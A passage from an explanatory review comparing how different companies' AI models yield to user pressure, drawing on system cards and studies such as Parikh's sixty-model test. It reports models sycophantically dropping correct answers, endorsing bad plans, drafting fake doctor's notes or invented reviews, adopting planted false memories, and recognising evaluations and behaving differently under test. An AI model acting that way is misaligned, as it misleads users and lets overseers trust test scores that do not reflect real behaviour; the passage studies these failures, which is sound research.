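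The two tests are too different to compare the sizes of these changes directly, but the results give little reason to assume that training a model to be frank about a user's partner will also make it correct the user's factual errors. On the MASK honesty test, Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, only matching the best earlier Claude models.

### The newest system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes alignment improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. These changes cover almost the whole training pipeline, so a reader can't attribute a better result to any one of them.

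The card's alignment chapter has headings for obeying restrictions, avoiding deception and gaming evaluations, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it may run them without reporting them separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a test called Blocker Deception, which tests whether a model deceives its users. A model could pass such a test and still drop a correct answer when someone objects.

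In its recent cards, Anthropic writes more about sycophancy than about its causes. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, it calls sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which a test that only penalises agreement would miss.

*Behold Mythos!*, a news article about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the successors' model card and earlier summaries. Readers therefore can't use that summary to link a change in behaviour to a new training choice.

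Another difficulty is that models may recognise tests and act differently as a result. Anthropic examines its models' internal activations for signs of this. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those with Opus 5.5, but objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the models' behaviour.

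Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview included tests for sycophancy. If a newer model recognises such tests more often and gives in less when it does, its score could improve while its behaviour with ordinary users stays the same. This concern applies to both Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

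Google's reported results are hard to compare across models. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes in the tone of refusals and in unjustified refusals, but Google warns that these results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the tests have been improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, all dated between May and October 2026. At that pace, readers can track a trend only if Google retests older models whenever it changes a test.

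Google also reveals little about whether it trains on the kind of user feedback that OpenAI blamed in 2025. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, gives Google no points in its *Google Transparency Report* on identifying which data from people's use of Google products went into the model.

Developers also decide which results to publish. OpenAI described the GPT-4o update in detail after millions of people had seen the model's sycophancy. A company that trains a model against sycophancy and finds no improvement has less reason to publish that result, so the published effects are probably larger than typical.

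## Comparisons between companies' models

Outside researchers can give every company's models the same test instead of relying on developers' own scores, but they can't see how the companies trained those models.

### Sixty models in the same conversations

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies between June and September 2026. The test consists of scenes, each with four user messages that become more insistent. Every model went through each scene twice and received the same messages whatever it replied. All the models had the same short system prompt, which asked for brief replies in plain conversational prose, and none had the default prompts that companies add to products such as ChatGPT.

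For each scene, Parikh decided in advance which position a model should keep. A model "folds" if it gives up that position in any of its replies.

| Scene | What the user wants | About a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| *Original three* | | |
| Multiplication | Agreement that 5 × 9 is 54 | Yes |
| Doctor's note | A note for a sick day the user did not take | No |
| Day trading | Encouragement to quit a job and trade | No |
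| *Later six* | | |
| Boiling water | Agreement that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere | Yes |
| Reference | A letter signed with a former manager's name | No |
| Reviews | Five invented customer reviews | No |
| Excluded data | A methods paragraph that omits three of eight study sites | No |
| Nursing school | Approval for leaving in the last semester to run an online shop | No |
| Shop lease | Assurance that an unaffordable lease will work out | No |

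Only the multiplication and boiling-water scenes test whether a model keeps a true belief. In the others, the user asks for a misleading document or for support for a bad plan.

Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI labelled every conversation. On 198 conversations, their labels closely matched Parikh's (Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Parikh and two students also labelled the manner of the replies, such as whether a model named the user's feelings, in 50 conversations. The three people agreed with each other less about manner than the labelling models did.

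### Generations and companies

Newer and more capable models tended to fold less. The rank correlation between fold rate and a public index of capability was −0.64 on the original scenes and −0.69 on the later ones. A value of −1 would mean that a more capable model always folded less. On the original scenes, the correlation with release date was −0.67. The trend with capability also held among models from OpenAI (−0.65), Anthropic (−0.60) and, more weakly, Google (−0.39), so it does not come only from differences between companies. It did not hold among Meta's four models.

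To measure the effect of the company, Parikh calculated

η² = variation between company averages / total variation between models

Shuffling the company labels at random gives an η² of about 0.16 on average, because small groups differ by chance. On the original scenes, η² was 0.27, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and adjusting for release date lowered it to 0.19. On the later scenes, η² was 0.44 before the adjustment and 0.55 after it, and both values were significant.

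| Company | Folded, original scenes | Folded, later scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 38% |
| Google | 25% | 44% |
| Meta | 38% | 58% |

xAI's models folded in 12% of the later conversations. According to Parikh, most of the separation between companies comes from the nursing-school scene, and from the turn in which the user asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" All the models together folded in 83% of these conversations. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 did so both times, and seven of them folded nowhere else. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards never folded until Claude Opus 5.5, which folded in both nursing-school conversations and one about the reference letter.

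No single scene can explain the whole range of fold rates across companies. Meta's rate is 51 percentage points above Anthropic's, and each of the six later scenes contributes at most about 17 points to a company's rate. The difference between companies is still significant without the nursing-school scene (p = 0.023), although η² falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

The evidence for company differences on facts is weaker. Models folded in only 12% of the boiling-water conversations, and Parikh does not report fold rates by company for the factual scenes alone. More capable models defended the fact explicitly more often (a correlation of 0.40), but the differences between companies were not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

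The companies' models differed more clearly in how they responded. Anthropic's models gave in least, and in 77% of the original conversations they kept their position while naming the user's feelings, compared with an average of 41% for all models. Training a model to be warm can make it accept more false beliefs, but Parikh's result suggests that a model can acknowledge feelings without giving in.

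### Newer models or more capable ones

Capability and release date are so closely correlated (0.92) that Parikh can't tell which one matters. Among models of similar age, the correlation between capability and fold rate was −0.23. Among models of similar capability, the correlation between release date and fold rate was −0.10. Neither correlation is statistically significant. Release date is also not a training choice, because companies change many things between releases.

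*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested seven models in discussions of moral dilemmas. Each model gave its view, read arguments from three copies of itself that had been assigned positions, and answered again. When all three copies disagreed with the original answer, the five more capable models turned against it in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two less capable models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B.

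GPT-4o came out before both of those smaller models but held its position better, which suggests that capability explains the difference better than release date does. GPT-5.4 fits this explanation less well, because under unanimous opposition the probability it gave its original answer fell by 0.38, about as much as for Phi-4 (0.36) and Qwen2.5 (0.39).

Wang and Koch also planted false memories in eight models by telling each one that it had previously chosen an answer it did not prefer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5 adopted the planted answer in 80 to 100% of trials, and the other five did so in 12 to 42%. But newer models were open to a wider range of opposing views. Their willingness to move towards another view dropped sharply when that view was about 4 to 4.6 points away on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 to 3.6 points for older models.

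Newer models were therefore harder to mislead about their own past answers, but more willing to consider a different opinion. Neither result measures how well they keep true beliefs, because the dilemmas have no correct answers. On 17 factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared.

Other studies also found no steady improvement. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The prompts included requests for praise as well as false premises, and the main judge was one of the Gemini 3.0 models tested. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend among models released since 2024. It mainly measured whether a model gave more considerations for a user's plan than against it, so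 it could have missed improvements in defending facts.

### Choosing the scenes and the right answer

Parikh chose the later scenes because models behaved differently in them. Of eight candidate scenes tried on 11 models, Parikh cut two because nearly every model kept its position. In one of these, "capital", the user again insists on something false, and models kept their position in 18 of 20 conversations.

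This is a sensible way to find differences, but it exaggerates their size in ordinary conversations. If the two rejected scenes had stayed in and no model had folded on them, Meta's fold rate would have been about 44% instead of 58%, and Anthropic's about 5% instead of 7%. The gap would have shrunk from 51 points to 38. The choice also left the later set with only one factual scene.

The fold rates also depend on Parikh's view of what a model should do. In one nursing-school conversation, GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice about leaving, then said it was happy for them and apologised for focusing on the risks. It said nothing false, and many people would find the reply reasonable. Parikh counts it as a fold because the model took back its warning. The trend across generations does not depend on this rule. When only endorsing the plan counted as a fold in such scenes, the correlation with capability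 was −0.67 on both sets.

A model can also apologise without changing its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) challenged 14 models in 2,310 scenarios, and in most cases where a model apologised, it maintained its claim, according to Parikh's summary. A test that treats every apology as capitulation would therefore penalise companies for training their models to be polite.

Some scenes hardly measure social pressure. In the scene about the doctor's note, 94% of the models' notes came in the first reply, before the user had pushed back. A company's score on this scene therefore mostly reflects which requests its models refuse. Training a model to refuse such requests does not necessarily make it better at defending a fact.

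### The form of the test

The same models can rank differently depending on when the pressure comes. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked models from five companies about images of clocks, tissue samples, mathematical figures and people. A user suggested a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Adopted wrong answer stated with the question | Adopted wrong answer stated afterwards |
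|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |

Gemini resisted best when the suggestion came with the question. When it came after the model had answered, Grok resisted best, and Claude gave way more often than Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Mini. In Parikh's scenes, however, Anthropic's models gave way least. A company's rank on one task is therefore a poor guide to how its models will do on another.

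The test conditions also differed between models. Grok and Mistral ran with high reasoning effort, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 Mini used their standard settings. Islam and colleagues tested each model only on the questions it had first answered correctly, which ranged from 46% of the questions for Mistral to 67% for Gemini. There were only 127 questions out of 462 that every one of the five models first answered correctly, so the models were mostly compared on different sets of questions.

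Companies also place their models in different products. An agent working on a long task may ask the user for feedback many times, and each round gives it another chance to give in. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, used simple follow-up messages to imitate this scaffolding (the repeated steps around a model). Six older models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive, and the user then contradicted every verdict.

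Jittham reports that the share of reviews judged truthful rose by 12.8 percentage points on average, and treats this as an increase in sycophancy. (The figures for the individual models average 11.2 points.) But a model that yields to the user can lower this share as well as raise it, because a user who disputes a verdict of "truthful" is arguing for "deceptive". The rise therefore does not measure how much more often models agreed with false claims.

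A more direct measure is how often models dropped a correct verdict, which they did in 13 to 27.5% of trials. Once the wrong verdicts they corrected are subtracted, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but Jittham reports an average fall of 6.3 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also involved no tools or real agent.

Parikh tested the models outside their products, which removed differences in scaffolding from the comparison. The results may therefore differ from what users of those products experience.

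### Firm answers and stubborn models

Differences in confidence are another confound. In the open assistants that Yao and colleagues tested, the median probability of the model's top answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Training that makes a company's models overconfident could raise their scores on a test of resistance to social pressure without teaching them anything about how to respond to it.

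Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that firmness could explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These two Anthropic models differed by 57 percentage points in how often they adopted a user's answer. That is more than Anthropic and Meta differ in Parikh's scenes, so a company's average can hide large differences between its models.

In Parikh's scenes, the user never corrects a mistake by the model, so a low fold rate on the factual scenes could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

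### Companies that learn from each other's models

Companies often train on one another's outputs, so a comparison of 13 companies may not offer 13 independent cases. Blank and colleagues traced much of the capitulation in the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 to preference pairs written by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Someone comparing the two organizations' models might wrongly attribute this effect to the institute's own principles or reward.

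Companies' models could also look alike because they learned from the same teacher models, even if the companies' own training choices differ. A company can also build on another company's base model. Nous Research, one of the 13 companies in Parikh's study, built its Hermes 3 models on Meta's Llama models.

Models from the same company aren't independent, because a new release can reuse its predecessor's data and reward models. Shuffling the company labels tests whether models from one company resemble each other more than chance would predict, but a significant result may reflect behavior that later models inherited from an early one, rather than a training choice the company repeated for each release.

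### Why larger models sometimes yield more

Parikh's results seem to contradict older work by Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy increased with model size. Blank and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 and Llama models gave in more often than smaller ones. Separating their results by the kind of objection removes part of the conflict.

| Model | Gave way to a bare objection | Gave way when the user named a wrong answer |
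|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

When the user named a wrong answer, the larger model gave in less in all three families. The user also states a specific falsehood, such as 5 × 9 = 54, in Parikh's factual scenes. The two studies' results are consistent for this kind of pressure.

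Older studies mostly compared models of different sizes from one generation, which had similar training. Parikh compared models released over three years, during which companies changed their training. Larger models could therefore yield more to social pressure within each generation, even if each new generation yielded less than the one before.

The effect of size can reverse from one generation to the next. In Keough's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.94 against 1.71), but the Gemini 3.0 Pro models were slightly less sycophantic than Gemini 3.0 Flash (1.46 against 1.53). We can't tell from these scores what Google changed between the two generations.

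The questions also differed, since Perez and colleagues asked for opinions. A larger model may be better both at working out what a user wants to hear and at multiplication, so it could agree with the user more often on opinions and less often on arithmetic.

### What would make a comparison more informative

Anthropic's low fold rate shows that at least one current training recipe can produce models that rarely give way in these scenes. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles that discourage sycophancy, yet their models' fold rates on the later scenes were 31 points apart, so publishing such principles is not enough to ensure a low rate. The comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the wording of the principles, how each company trains on them, or something unrelated.

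Companies could make their releases more informative by changing one thing at a time. Suppose company A adds examples of keeping correct answers to its fine-tuning data, and its next model yields in 15% of conversations instead of 30%. Over the same period, company B makes no such change, and its rate falls from 30% to 22%. The estimated effect of the new examples is

(15 − 30) − (22 − 30) = −7 percentage points

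Subtracting B's improvement removes the effect of changes that affected both companies, but only if A would otherwise have improved as much as B. This is hard to check with a single pair of companies. Company A could get better evidence from an ablation.

If companies disclosed their training recipes, it would help researchers find out what differs between two models. But with only 13 companies and dozens of differences, statistics alone could not separate the causes. Comparing assistants built on the same base model would remove differences in pretraining. Huang and Cai found that such assistants can still yield to pressure on different questions, so researchers should compare answers question by question as well as on average. They should also train each recipe several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

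When the base model and training recipe are both available, researchers can swap one component between developers' pipelines. Blank and colleagues made this kind of swap between two Allen Institute models, training Tülu 3 on Olmo 3's preference pairs.
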